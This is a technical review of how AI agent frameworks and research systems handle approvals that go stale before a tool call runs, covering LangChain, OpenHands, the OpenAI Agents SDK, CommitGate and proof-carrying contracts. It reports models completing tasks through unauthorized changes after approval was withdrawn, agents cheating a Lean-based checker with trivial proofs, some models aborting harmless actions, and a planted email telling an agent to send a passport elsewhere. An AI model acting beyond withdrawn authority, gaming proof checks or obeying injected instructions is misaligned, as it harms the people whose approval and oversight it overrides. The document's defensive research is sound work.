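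The vendors' labels support this division. They classified four of the five outdated approvals as time-of-check to time-of-use flaws and none of the other 12. Each fix checks one more fact, usually just before the command runs. These fixes are quick to make, but the next flaw may involve a different fact, such as the folder, the machine or the program's settings.

Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the split between 12 and five mostly describes one product, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't offer it as an estimate of how common each failure is. Some decisions about which advisories to include were also close. A language model applying the same rules to 21 candidates reached the same decision on 18.

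### How three frameworks handle an approval

In LangChain, a developer can list the tools that need review. When the model calls one of them, the framework saves the agent's state and waits. In version 1.4.4, which Santos-Grueiro examined, it shows the reviewer all the pending calls and gets back a list of decisions in the same order. An approval doesn't identify its call, so LangChain matches the two by position. If an interface displays the calls in a different order, it has to put the decisions back in the original order, or LangChain may apply an approval to the wrong call.

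LangChain has since added a mode in which each call has its own identifier and the reviewer answers it separately. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* documentation recommends this mode for new agents, and the company plans to make it the default in the next major release. The mode prevents mix-ups between calls, but the tool still runs as soon as the answer arrives, no matter how long the reviewer took.

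Developers can also write their own rule for which calls need review, but the documentation warns that LangChain applies the rule again when the agent resumes. If the rule no longer requires review at that point, the tool runs and LangChain ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. Suppose a rule requires review only at night. An agent proposes a deletion at 5 a.m., a reviewer rejects it at 9 a.m., and the deletion goes ahead. The documentation tells developers to write rules that always give the same result for the same call.

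OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, runs every pending action once the user confirms (Santos-Grueiro examined version 1.47.0). Neither LangChain nor OpenHands rechecks the approval rules or the state of outside systems when the tool runs.

Version 0.23.1 of the OpenAI Agents SDK ties each approval decision to the call's identifier and to a fingerprint of its arguments, a short code that changes if the arguments do. The SDK looks up the decision just before the call runs, so an approval for $40 doesn't work for $400. *Loopjacking* (2026) reports that two slightly earlier versions also rejected operations altered after approval.

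A fingerprint of the approved arguments can't show that a colleague has already paid the refund, because the arguments are still the same. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* documentation explains how to store a paused run in a database and resume it later, by which time the facts behind an approval may have changed. Developers can also let one approval cover all later calls to a tool, which saves the reviewer work but means agreeing to arguments that don't exist yet.

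Santos-Grueiro tested five models on a support ticket system that used LangChain's approval step. After a model requested an edit to a ticket, a script withdrew the approval or altered something the approval depended on. The script's change happened as planned in 23 of the 25 runs. In those runs, LangChain carried out all 28 waiting writes, although none was still authorised. The models couldn't have prevented this, because LangChain gave them no turn between the script's change and the write.

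In a separate test without any interference, each model put two writes to the same ticket into one message, and both had approval for version 7 of the ticket. The first write created version 8, so the second no longer had a valid approval, but LangChain applied it anyway. This counts as a failure only because the test's policy tied each approval to one version of the whole ticket. A company may be happy with both writes if they change unrelated fields, but probably not if the first closes an account and the second sends money to it.

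### The file that somebody locks

Fernandez argues that no amount of care in the check itself can solve the problem of outdated decisions. In the example of the file that an agent may write to only while nobody has locked it, the failure takes three steps:

1. The agent asks to write to the file. Nobody has locked it, so the checking program allows the write and records its decision.
2. Another process locks the file.
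3. The write runs because the recorded decision allows it, although the file is now locked.

In symbols, the sequence is

*s*₀ —decide→ *s*₀ —*e*→ *s*₁ —run *a*→ *T*(*s*₁, *a*)

where *a* is the write, *s*₀ is the state before the lock, *e* is the locking, *s*₁ is the state after it, and *T*(*s*₁, *a*) is the result of writing in that state. The admissibility function Adm(*s*₀, *a*) is true, so the decision was correct when the program made it. But Adm(*s*₁, *a*) is false, and *s*₁ is the state in which the write takes effect.

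Fernandez calls a system "split" if it decides and acts in separate steps, so that something else can happen in between. A system with an atomic decision boundary does both in one indivisible step:

*F*(*s*, *a*) = (*d*, *s*′)

where *d* is the decision and *s*′ is the state that results. If the other process locks the file before this step, the system refuses the write. If it tries to lock the file afterwards, the write has already finished, and it was admissible.

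Every split system has at least one possible sequence of events in which it carries out an inadmissible action, while an atomic system has none. This theorem rests on two sets of assumptions. First, the rules must depend on something that can change, so that an outside event can make some action inadmissible after the checking program has allowed it. Second, the system can't prevent, delay or reorder outside events, which can happen at any moment between the decision and the action. The checking program sees only the present state and can't predict the next one.

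With these assumptions, the proof only has to place the outside event in the gap. (It also needs the allowed action and the harmful event to concern the same action, which the assumptions don't state but the file example satisfies.) The result is more useful for showing which fixes fail. More detailed rules don't help, because the program's answer was already correct for the state it read. A shared register of locks doesn't close the gap either, since another process can update the register just after the program reads it. Checking again immediately before the write shortens the gap but doesn't close it, because the second check and the write are still two steps.

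Fernandez classifies some widely used access-control systems as split, including AWS's access management and Open Policy Agent, a program that makes access decisions for other applications. In a split system, an administrator might remove an employee's editing role just after the check, and the employee's write would still go through. Fernandez classifies Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, as partly atomic. It ties its check on an object fairly closely to saving that object, but a quota shared by several objects can change between the check and the save. Fernandez bases the classification on how these systems are designed and doesn't measure how often they fail.

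### When the reviewer's decision goes stale

Fernandez shows that the same problem returns when a person reviews the difficult cases. Escalating an action only adds the request to a list. If the reviewer later allows the action, it runs in the state at that time, which may differ from the state that led to the request. The reviewer therefore has to judge the action against the current state, which can change again between the decision and the action. Fernandez proves that escalation keeps the guarantee if and only if the final check and the action happen in one step.

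Human review often makes the gap much longer. A program can act on a decision within milliseconds, but a request may wait hours until somebody is free to review it. In the refund example, the manager could look up the order before clicking "approve" and confirm that nobody has paid the customer. That would catch a refund issued while the request was waiting, but not one the colleague issues after the click and before the agent's call runs.

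A company could lock the order from the moment the manager opens the request until the refund has gone through. This would effectively make the check and the payment one step, but nobody else could work on the order in the meantime, however long the manager took. Alternatively, the software could check the order again as part of the payment itself. The manager's approval would then apply only if nobody else had already paid the refund, and that condition would have to be built into the software.

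### Where the theorem doesn't apply

The theorem doesn't apply if nothing else can change the relevant state between the check and the action. A single agent that edits files in its own sandbox, one call at a time, can safely check before it writes. The theorem also doesn't apply to rules that ignore changeable facts. If a policy forbids an agent from deleting any database, a refusal can't go out of date unless somebody edits the policy.

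Locks and database transactions can also prevent the failure, but only if they cover both the check and the action. Fernandez counts them as ways to build an atomic boundary, not as exceptions to the theorem. Systems commonly get permission from a policy program and then make the change in a transaction. The transaction ensures that the database saves all of the change or none of it, but the permission may have lapsed before the transaction began.

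The assumption that outside events can happen at the worst possible moment is also deliberately pessimistic. If such events are rare, a split system will seldom do something inadmissible, and Fernandez accepts that it can still be useful, for example because it is faster. An occasional outdated write may be acceptable when an agent edits a draft document, but probably not when it makes payments, especially if a reviewer's delay gives other people hours to change something.

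The theorem is also of little help with the more common failure in Santos-Grueiro's collection, the 12 approvals that never covered what ran. An atomic system applies its rules at the right moment, but those rules can still be wrong. Even if OpenClaw had checked the machine in the same step as running the command, the check would have made no difference as long as the approval didn't identify the machine.

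### Do models notice that they have lost authority?

If the software doesn't check again, the agent itself might notice that an approval no longer holds. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks in which an agent made lasting changes on local services. The instructions permitted a change only while the approval and the conditions it was given under still held. Partway through, the service's owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on.

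Some runs gave the agent no signal of the change. In others, a factual notice of the change arrived with the result of the agent's preparations. In a third set, the agent had a tool to check the status of its approval at any time. The services did not enforce the rule in any of these runs, so each result depended on what the agent did. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with the agent completing the task through an unauthorized change.

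| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Checked the status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |

The counts for Claude Fable 5 are out of fewer runs because Anthropic's API refused many requests under its cybersecurity rules. The refusals were concentrated in certain tasks, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others.

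The first column overstates how careless the models were. In 22 of the 36 cases, the owner withdrew the approval or the agent's right to act, which the agent could not detect without a signal. The agent could have found the other 14 changes by checking the records again. GPT-5.6 Sol still completed 8 of those 14 tasks without authority, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 9, and Gemma completed 13. The models had been given the rule, but they often relied on facts they had read earlier.

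The notice worked much better than the status tool for every model except GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked the tool after the change in 34 of its 36 runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 obeyed every notice but checked the tool in only a third of its runs, and the tool reduced its unauthorized completions only from 30 to 22. Qwen never checked after the change. Developers who want agents to respect a withdrawn approval should therefore notify them of the withdrawal, not just give them a way to check for it.

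A notice has to reach the model before it sends the write. In 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorized completions with a notice, the model had already sent the write together with its preparations. Santos-Grueiro also compared 22 pairs of runs that were identical until the change and in which the notice came before any write. Qwen's unauthorized completions fell from 14 to 3, so even this small model usually followed a notice that it received early enough. LangChain's approval step leaves no room for such a notice because the model has no turn before the write.

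Giving up too easily after a notice doesn't seem to have been a large problem here. GPT-5.6 Sol finished 11 of the 36 tasks with valid authority after a notice, and left 24 unfinished without making an unauthorized change. Stopping was usually right, since 22 of the changes permanently ended the agent's authority.

Models were much less discerning in a simpler experiment, where they saw the result of a validity check and could only commit the action or abort it. GPT-5.6 Sol committed just 4 of the 215 actions that the check had flagged as invalid, but it also aborted all 54 harmless ones in favour of another check, which the experiment didn't allow. Claude Sonnet 5.5 committed none of the flagged actions and 22 of the 54 harmless ones. Qwen committed nearly everything, including 207 flagged actions. A low rate of unauthorised actions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much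 permitted work the agent refuses.

### Full marks for unauthorized changes

Benchmarks for agents may miss this kind of failure. τ-bench tests customer service agents, which use tools to change a shop's database while a language model plays the customer. Its scorer compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced.

Santos-Grueiro took three of its tasks (changing an address, returning an order and cancelling an order) and added a permission that the customer could revoke, recorded in a separate service. In one version, the permission disappeared immediately before the agent's first change to the database, too late for the agent to notice. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemma and the two Claude models made the unauthorised change in all three tasks. The scorer gave them full credit each time because the final database was exactly as expected, but the database did not show whether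 the permission still existed when the agent acted.

In another version, the permission disappeared when the agent first checked its status, and the check returned a notice. The same four models then correctly withheld the change in every task, but the scorer counted every task as a failure.

The original τ-bench tasks have no permission to revoke, so this isn't a fault in the benchmark as designed. But many companies judge an agent by whether the finished work looks right, and that test misses the same problem. Santos-Grueiro recommends reporting authorisation separately from task success. To do that, an evaluator needs a record of which permissions were valid when the agent made each change, because the finished work doesn't show this.

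## What does checking authority at the moment of commit require?

LangChain carried out writes after their approval had lapsed because nothing rechecked the approval at the time of the write. The natural place for that check is the commit point, the last moment when a system can still withhold an effect. The commit point lies inside the sink, the component that makes an effect permanent. For a database write, the sink is the database. The sink also has to check the right facts. If it confirms only that a manager approved a refund and that the order hasn't changed, it could still pay one customer a refund that the manager approved for another.

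Santos-Grueiro calls the full requirement commit-time authorization. When an effect becomes permanent, one complete justification must exist for it, consisting of:

- a live grant, which is a recorded permission or approval that has not expired and that nobody has withdrawn
- current premises, the facts that the grant relied on, such as the version of a ticket that the approver saw
- finished dependencies, such as a test that had to pass first
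- a binding to the exact effect, so that the evidence names this operation on this target with these values
- an eligible path, which means that the line of work behind the action is still active (if an agent tries two plans in parallel and drops one, an action from the dropped plan is no longer eligible)

A company's policy lists which of these a given effect needs, but every policy must require the grant and the binding. In symbols, the condition is

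Authorized(*s*, *a*) ⇔ ∃ *J* ∈ *C* : Valid(*s*, *a*, *J*)

where *s* is the state at the commit point, *a* is the exact effect and *C* is the set of justifications on offer. Valid is true if every required piece of evidence in *J* holds in state *s* for effect *a*. The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one", so a single justification has to pass on every count.

### A ticket with two approvals

Suppose an agent proposes a change to a support ticket. Somebody approves the change while the ticket is at version 7 (approval 3). The ticket then moves to version 8, and somebody approves the same change at version 8 (approval 4). The approver later withdraws approval 4, but approval 3 stays on record.

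| Evidence | Is the approval live? | Is the ticket version current? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 with version 7 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 with version 8 | No | Yes |
| Approval 3 with version 8 | Yes | Yes |

A program that checks each fact separately accepts the mixture in the last row. It finds a live approval, approval 3, and then finds that the version recorded with approval 4 matches the current one. Both pieces of evidence are genuine, but no live approval covers the current version of the ticket.

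The formula requires a single justification that supplies every kind of evidence, but the program has confirmed only that each kind comes from some justification, possibly from different ones. Each piece of evidence can carry a signed identifier of its justification, so that the checking program can reject a combination from different justifications. The agent can still use a later approval than the first one it received. Approval 4 would have authorized the change on its own if nobody had withdrawn it, however outdated approval 3 was.

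How much the mixture matters depends on what changed in version 8. The first approver probably wouldn't have minded a corrected spelling mistake, but would have minded a note that the customer no longer wants the change. Santos-Grueiro found such mixing only in cases built to produce it, so it is a weakness in one way of checking but is not yet known to have caused real incidents.

The rule against combining grants also predates this example. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) required a single live lease (a temporary grant) to cover everything an action does. The user sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and only a fresh grant from the user can raise it. But these leases don't record premises such as the ticket's version.

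### CommitGate

CommitGate is Santos-Grueiro's program for applying the condition. (It has nothing to do with the CommitGate in AlvianTech's *From Policy to Commit* (2026), a working paper that uses the name for its own control over when actions may run.) The agent proposes an effect and passes along the identifiers of possible justifications. An adapter, which is trusted code written for the service in question, then gets the evidence from whoever owns it. The approval service supplies the grant, for example, and the ticket service supplies the version. CommitGate goes through the justifications in order:

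1. It checks that each required kind of evidence is present. If something is missing, it makes a note of this and moves on to the next justification.
2. It checks that each piece of evidence comes from the party that the policy trusts for it.
3. It looks up the current state to see whether the evidence still holds.
4. It checks that the evidence names exactly the proposed effect.
5. It sends the effect to the sink as soon as one justification has passed.

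If no justification passes, CommitGate refuses the effect and reports whether any was incomplete or all were complete but invalid. The distinction helps developers because missing evidence may point to a faulty setup, while an outdated approval usually means the agent should ask again.

The sink then has to repeat the check under the same lock, or in the same database transaction, as the write, because somebody may withdraw the approval after CommitGate looks it up. It's better for the sink to repeat the whole selection than to recheck only the justification CommitGate picked. If CommitGate picked approval 3 and somebody has since withdrawn it, a sink that repeats the selection can still make the change under approval 4, if that is live, whereas a sink that rechecks only approval 3 refuses the change unnecessarily.

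CommitGate adds little safety when the sink checks everything itself. Santos-Grueiro compared four defences on three small services, with 12 authorized and 12 unauthorized cases for each defence. All four let the authorized cases through. With no check, all 12 unauthorized effects also went through, and with a recheck of the target just before the write, nine did. A sink that checked the full condition stopped all 12, and putting CommitGate in front of it stopped the same 12. CommitGate refused some of these effects earlier and identified the missing evidence in three cases. It is necessary for safety only if the sink leaves part of the check to it. Git, for example, can check a grant's record and the old value of the target in one step, but it can't verify who issued the evidence.

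Mistakes in an adapter can undo the protection. In one version of the test services, a grant named only an epoch (a counter that tracks changes to approvals) and not the effect it was for, so both protected designs accepted grants for other effects. A 30-line change that put the whole effect into the signed grant stopped all six such attempts. An adapter can also be too strict. When the evidence depended on a service-wide counter, both designs refused all nine harmless cases in one test, including one where somebody had only replaced an approval for a different effect. When the evidence was limited to facts about the effect, all nine went through.

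### When another service holds the approval

A lock in the ticket service can't stop a manager from withdrawing an approval in a separate approval service. Santos-Grueiro handles this with a single-use reservation. The approval service checks the justification against its own records and issues a signed reservation for the exact effect, with the ticket's version, an expiry time and a number that works only once. The ticket service checks the reservation, marks the number as used and makes the change, all in one step.

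The table shows the results of 300 runs in which somebody withdrew an approval but the ticket stayed the same. Every run of a given combination had the same result.

| Defence | Approval withdrawn before the final check | Approval withdrawn after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change applied | Change applied |
| Ticket service checks the ticket's version | Change applied | Change applied |
| Recheck of both services before the write | Refused | Change applied |
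| CommitGate with a reservation | Refused | Refused |

In the last row, CommitGate's own check had already passed in the second case, but the approval service then refused to issue a reservation.

A reservation that has already gone out stays valid until it expires, even if somebody withdraws the approval behind it. The longest possible time between issuing a reservation and using it is

*τ* + 2*ε*

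where *τ* is the reservation's lifetime and each service's clock is within *ε* of the true time. The clock error counts twice because the approval service's clock may be fast when it sets the expiry time and the ticket service's clock may be slow when it reads it. With a lifetime of one second and clocks accurate to a millisecond, a withdrawal could take up to 1.002 seconds to become fully effective. The same applies to dependencies and the path, which the approval service checks only when it issues the reservation.

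The 300 runs did not test this window, because every withdrawal came before the reservation. Santos-Grueiro tested it separately with a simulated clock. A reservation issued at tick 10 and set to expire at tick 12 still worked at tick 12, although the approval was withdrawn at tick 11. The ticket service refused it at tick 13. For withdrawals to take effect immediately, the approval service would have to be able to cancel reservations, or both services would have to carry out the commit together.

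A company can shorten the window, but legitimate actions may then run out of time. When 16 workers, each changing a different ticket, sent requests through one client program, a typical request took 342 milliseconds to go from reservation to write, and almost none succeeded with reservations that lasted 100 milliseconds. With a separate process for each worker, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds and more than 95% succeeded. When 16 workers tried to change the same ticket, only one succeeded, because its write produced a new version and the other 15 had reservations for the old one. Those 15 have to start again, even if their reservations last longer.

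CommitGate's first check took an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler program. Both programs applied the same policy and used reservations, so this difference leaves out most of the delay. The whole path, including the reservation and the write, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, which hardly matters for an agent that spends seconds on each model call.

### Tests with working agents

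Santos-Grueiro also tested the check on agents that fix software. Each agent ran on OpenHands and had to repair an old bug in Requests, a Python library, and then publish the result. A release service outside the agent's sandbox held two permissions, one for publishing to production and one for staging. In some runs, the service withdrew the production permission just after the agent had read it, without telling the agent.

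GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this 12 times against a service that checked only the state of the code repository, and all 12 unauthorized versions went to production. In 12 more runs, the service also checked the permission in the same step as the publication, and no unauthorized version went to production. The models published to staging instead in 11 of these runs and stopped in the other. When nobody withdrew the permission, all 12 versions went to production. Every version the models published passed its tests, including the unauthorized ones, so testing the code would not have exposed the problem.

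The production results follow from the test's design, because a service that checks the permission must refuse a write once it has been withdrawn, and no other service can refuse on those grounds. The useful finding is that the agents handled refusals sensibly and didn't keep trying. But their instructions told them to use staging if they lost the production permission, so this is weaker evidence about agents without such instructions. Gemma and Qwen, the two smaller models, published in only 2 of their 32 runs and mostly failed before reaching that stage.

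Santos-Grueiro wrote a LangChain adapter that checks the evidence before a tool runs, and left LangChain's own approval step unchanged. The ticket service checks the evidence again as part of the write. In 12 scripted cases and a control, LangChain alone applied 14 writes, eight of them without authority. With the adapter, the system refused six attempts before the tool ran and three at the ticket service. It also refused all 28 of the writes that LangChain had carried out after somebody withdrew or changed what the approval depended on.

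In a further 120 runs, models chose their own tools and attempted 131 writes. The system applied the 62 that had a current approval for exactly that write and refused the other 69. Some refusals were arguably unnecessary. Changes to fields that the agent hadn't read caused 16 of them, because each approval again applied to one version of the whole ticket. A company could tie approvals to particular fields instead, but it would have to decide which fields matter for each kind of change.

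An agent also needs a legitimate way to continue after a refusal. In the tests on local services where the owner changed something during the task, each model had 42 protected runs in which it could still continue legitimately, for example by getting a new version number or finishing a missing step. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30 of them, Gemma in 27, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16 and Qwen in 9. Claude Fable 5 did so in all 29 that its provider allowed it to finish. The protected runs had no unauthorized effects, but the test design also guaranteed this, because the service and the scoring program applied the same rule. A more informative result is that the service refused no writes in runs where nothing had changed.

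### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro used Lean to prove that every effect in the sink's log had a complete and valid justification when the sink applied it. The proof holds even if other parties withdraw grants, change versions or cancel work between the sink's steps. It assumes that no write bypasses the sink and that the final check and the write happen as one indivisible step. Counterexamples, also checked in Lean, show that an unauthorized effect can get through if the sink relies on an earlier selection or a program writes to the database directly.

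The proof also assumes that the evidence is accurate. If an approval service reused an identifier or attached version 8 to approval 3, it would present the mixture from the ticket example as a single justification, and CommitGate would accept it. The model assumes that nobody can forge signatures, and it doesn't cover crashes or policy changes. Lean also doesn't check that the Python services behave like the model.

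The most demanding assumption is that the policy lists every fact that matters. If a policy leaves out the supplier's credit limit, an agent can exceed that limit however carefully the sink checks everything else. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) provides some evidence of how much such an omission can matter. Shu's own checking program, BSC-R, compares the facts behind an authorization with the facts at the commit point. When Shu changed facts that BSC-R records, the program stopped all 4,403 invalid actions and allowed all 5,899 valid ones.

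Shu then ran BSC-R on 2,560 attacks from *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), which describes a rival design that passes signed security information from one component to the next. BSC-R let through 25% of the attacks, Shu's reimplementation of CommitGuard (the forerunner of CommitGate) 44.5%, and the *CONTINUITY* system none. Most of BSC-R's failures involved facts it doesn't record, such as where a piece of data came from or which component signed it.

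These figures don't rank the systems fairly. The researchers who built the winning system also produced the suite, and Santos-Grueiro objects that Shu's reimplementation used a different policy and sink. When Santos-Grueiro tried the ticket example on the *CONTINUITY* system, it refused to combine the two approvals but let a version-7 permit change the ticket at version 8, because it doesn't treat the version as a premise. Each system missed facts it doesn't represent, so a company that adopts one still has to find out which facts matter in its own business.

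### Identical facts or compatible facts

Trusted software can avoid choosing those facts in advance by recording every value it shows the model. He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, use the example of a purchasing agent that reads stock levels, a supplier's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval before it proposes an order. At the commit point, the system compares the recorded values with the current facts in one of two ways.

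Under the strict rule, which He and Yu call cognitive serializability, the order goes through only if all the values are still the same and stay the same until the database has saved the order. (Serializability means that database transactions running at the same time have the same result as if they had run one after another.) The issuer can revoke a certificate without changing the file, so the software also records that this was the supplier's current certificate and checks that separately.

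Under the weaker rule, the facts may change as long as the order is still acceptable under the new ones. The system has to check the new facts together, because changes that are harmless separately can make the order unacceptable when combined. Suppose an agent orders goods for $30 when the company already owes the supplier $20 and its limit is $100. If the debt rises to $45, the total is $75, which is within the limit. If the limit falls to $70 instead, the total is $50, which is also within the limit. If both happen, the total of $75 exceeds the $70 limit.

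In a simulation where outside facts changed during 20% of the transactions, the strict rule allowed 80.1% of the orders and the weaker rule allowed 92.8%. The checks added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each commit. He and Yu report that their prototype gave the correct answer in all 28 test scenarios, but one of these contradicts their definition. In that scenario, an order for 60 units arrives when the existing exposure is 45 and the limit is 80. They first give this as an example of an order the system must refuse, since the total is 105, but in their results they count the weaker rule's acceptance of it as correct. Either the prototype exceeded the limit or they described the test wrongly, and the perfect score is unreliable until they explain which.

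The strict rule doesn't require anyone to decide which facts influenced the model, which is often impossible to know, but it can let a trivial change block a sound order. The weaker rule requires somebody to write a test of what is acceptable for each kind of operation, as Santos-Grueiro's policies also do. Both rules depend on a complete record, so if the agent reads a file through a route that the software doesn't monitor, the guarantee doesn't cover that file.

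The two designs also handle withdrawn approvals differently. In He and Yu's design, the approval service keeps the approval in force until the database has saved the effect, so a manager who wants to withdraw it has to wait. This avoids the gap that an expiring reservation leaves, but if a message gets lost and nobody can establish whether the order went through, the approval may stay locked indefinitely. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the wait lasts only until the reservation expires.

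### Effects that no sink can lock

All of these guarantees depend on a sink that can check authority and act in one step. A company can build that into its own database, but a mail server that delivers to outside recipients cannot make delivery conditional on an approval in the sender's systems, and nobody can undo the delivery afterwards.

The usual answer is to hold the message back until the rest of the task is certain. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The system makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, though perhaps for a fee. It holds the email in a queue and notifies the agent only that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

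In a test with 500 emails that should not have gone out, Atomix sent none. A system that tried to reverse completed steps sent 400, since it could not reverse an email. Both delivered all 500 legitimate emails. Two older methods also stopped every bad email, but they needed more code for each tool. Atomix's protection depends on a developer correctly marking email as irreversible. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately marked it wrong, 300 of the 500 bad emails went out.

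Atomix determines whether the rest of the task is ready, but leaves the application to check authority. Santos-Grueiro combined Atomix with CommitGate and a database that checked the grant as part of the write. Without the grant check, Atomix released ten publications, six of them unauthorized. With it, the system released the four authorized ones and refused the other six, two of them only at the final check in the database. An email would have no such final check. *Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar queue, which releases an outside action only if the necessary authority is present. Somebody could still withdraw an approval between release and delivery.

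Holding effects back also doesn't work well when a task has several irreversible ones. An agent that has to buy a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable hotel room must buy one first. If the second purchase fails, the customer has paid for half a trip. Trofimov and Novikov argue in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) that no software on the agent's side can prevent this in general. Both sellers would have to support a preliminary step in which they promise to complete the sale, and most online services don't.

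Sometimes the agent can't tell whether its action took effect. Suppose it pays an invoice and the connection drops before the reply arrives. If it pays again, the supplier may get the money twice. If it assumes the payment went through, the invoice may remain unpaid. If it asks for a refund, it may get back money it never sent. The payment service can solve this by recognizing repeated requests or letting the agent look up the outcome, but the standard MCP labels can't fully describe such features. Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools in July 2026 and found that only 3.1% were marked as capable of destructive changes. For the rest, a developer usually has to read each tool's documentation to find out what it can undo.

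*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services change to suit agents. A service would label each of a task's actions with the task's identifier, so that it could reverse them together. It would also accept writes that apply only if the facts the agent read are still true, and provisional writes that expire after a time. This would suit hotel rooms and rented servers, where the provider can take back what it has given. The paper leaves open how long a provider should keep a provisional booking for an agent whose task may take hours.

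## Can an agent's action carry proof that it is allowed?

CommitGate gathers evidence about an action from the services that hold it and works out whether the action may run. Its signed claims show who issued each piece of evidence, and its Lean proofs are about the gate rather than any particular action. In another approach, the agent submits each action with a proof that it is allowed, and the gate only checks the proof.

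*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) traces this idea to proof-carrying code, which Necula introduced in 1997. Someone who wants a computer to run an unfamiliar program supplies a mathematical proof that the program is safe, and the computer checks the proof before running it. In 1999, Appel and Felten applied the same method to access control with proof-carrying authentication, in which whoever asks for access has to prove that the policy permits it. Finding a proof may take a long search, but checking one only means going through its steps. An untrusted party can therefore do the searching, and only the small program that checks the proof has to be reliable.

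Necula's proofs were about programs, but a proof about a program isn't enough for an agent. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email add-on whose code sends whatever text the model supplies. A legitimate version comes with instructions to fill in a fixed template, and a malicious one with instructions to copy a credential into the message. Both contain the same code, so no proof about the code can distinguish them. The difference shows only in the agent's call to the add-on, so newer designs attach the evidence to the call.

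People now use the word "proof" for three quite different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it shows | What one still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The action can't break a stated rule, given a description of what the tools do | The program that checks the proof, the rule and the description of the tools |
| Cryptographic proof | Somebody knows private facts that satisfy a policy | The encoding of the policy, the setup of the proof system and the source of the facts |
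| Receipt | What a system recorded about its decisions and actions | The system that wrote the record, including that it left nothing out |

### A contract for a family trip

In Ciliberto and colleagues' main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which may favour hotels that pay the agency a commission. The two sides therefore sign a formal contract with three rules that must hold at every moment:

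- The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees.
- The passport may go only to the consulate.
- Every hotel the agent books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

A language model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels from photos and reviews, and both sides choose the model and prompt in advance. The agent runs inside a closed environment called the Airlock, which also holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. The agent can act only through the tools in the contract, and it must attach a proof to every call.

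The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that the booking obeys the contract, and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent then requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same recorded 5. The Hotel Aurora gets an 8, and the agent books it for the first night at €900.

Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. The Airlock rejects that call too because the address isn't the consulate's, so it doesn't have to recognize the email as an attack. It also rejects the agent's attempt to collect the fee before the consulate grants the visa. Once the family has its three nights and its visa, the agent can prove that the job is complete, and the Airlock pays the €300 without asking the family again. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days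 pass, the family gets the €300 back.

### What the agent has to prove

The Airlock describes the situation as a state, which lists whatever matters to the contract, such as the money committed and the places the passport has gone. *C*(*s*) is true if state *s* obeys the contract. Each tool has a model *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′), which is true if a call with input *i* that starts in state *s* could pass through state *s*′. The agent sees only part of the state, called its view, *v*. To make a call, it has to prove that for every state *s* with View(*s*) = *v* and *C*(*s*),

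∃*s*′ *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) and ∀*s*′ (*D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) ⇒ *C*(*s*′))

The second half requires the contract to hold throughout the call, regardless of what happens or what facts are hidden from the agent. When the agent books the Aurora, it doesn't know the final charge, but the tool's model limits the charge to €900, including fees. The agent hasn't committed any other money, so every possible outcome stays under €2,000.

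The first half requires the tool's model to list at least one possible outcome. Without it, a call with no listed outcomes would pass automatically, because no listed outcome would break the contract. The payment tool also relies on this condition. Its model lists outcomes only when the job is complete, so the agent has to prove completion before it can collect the fee.

The Airlock itself writes the statement to be proved and accepts only a proof of that statement. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have cheated another Lean-based system by changing the notation so that a trivial proof would pass.

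They argue that this approach restricts an agent less than fixed rules do. A €600 nightly cap would keep the trip within budget, but it would reject a first night at €900 followed by two at €500, which is also within budget. They prove that, given the tool models and what the agent can see, any safe gate allows only calls that the agent could in principle prove safe.

The travel contract hardly needs proofs, however, because an ordinary gate could keep a running total, look up the hotel's rating and check the passport's recipient against a list. Proofs are more useful when it is hard to work out in advance which calls are safe, for example because several tools affect the same budget.

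### Changes before the call runs

The state may change while the agent looks for a proof and the Airlock checks it. The agent must therefore prove that the call will still be safe after a certain number of rounds of the Airlock's control routine, which runs between calls. If more rounds than that pass, the request expires.

The control routine can also step in to protect the contract. In another example, a company lets an agent run cloud jobs within a budget *B*. The jobs keep costing money while they shut down. The routine may therefore wait until its next check only if

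*b* + *r*(*p* + *h*) ≤ *B*

where *b* is the bill so far, *r* is the most the jobs can cost per minute, *p* is the number of minutes until the next check and *h* is the number of minutes the jobs need to stop. If the jobs cost up to $10 a minute and need three minutes to stop, and the next check is a minute away, the routine can wait only while at least $40 of the budget is left. Otherwise it stops the jobs.

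Fernandez proved that a separate check can go out of date if outside events can happen at any moment before the action. Ciliberto and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting what those events can change. The tool models must include every relevant outside change, and each proof must cover all of those changes.

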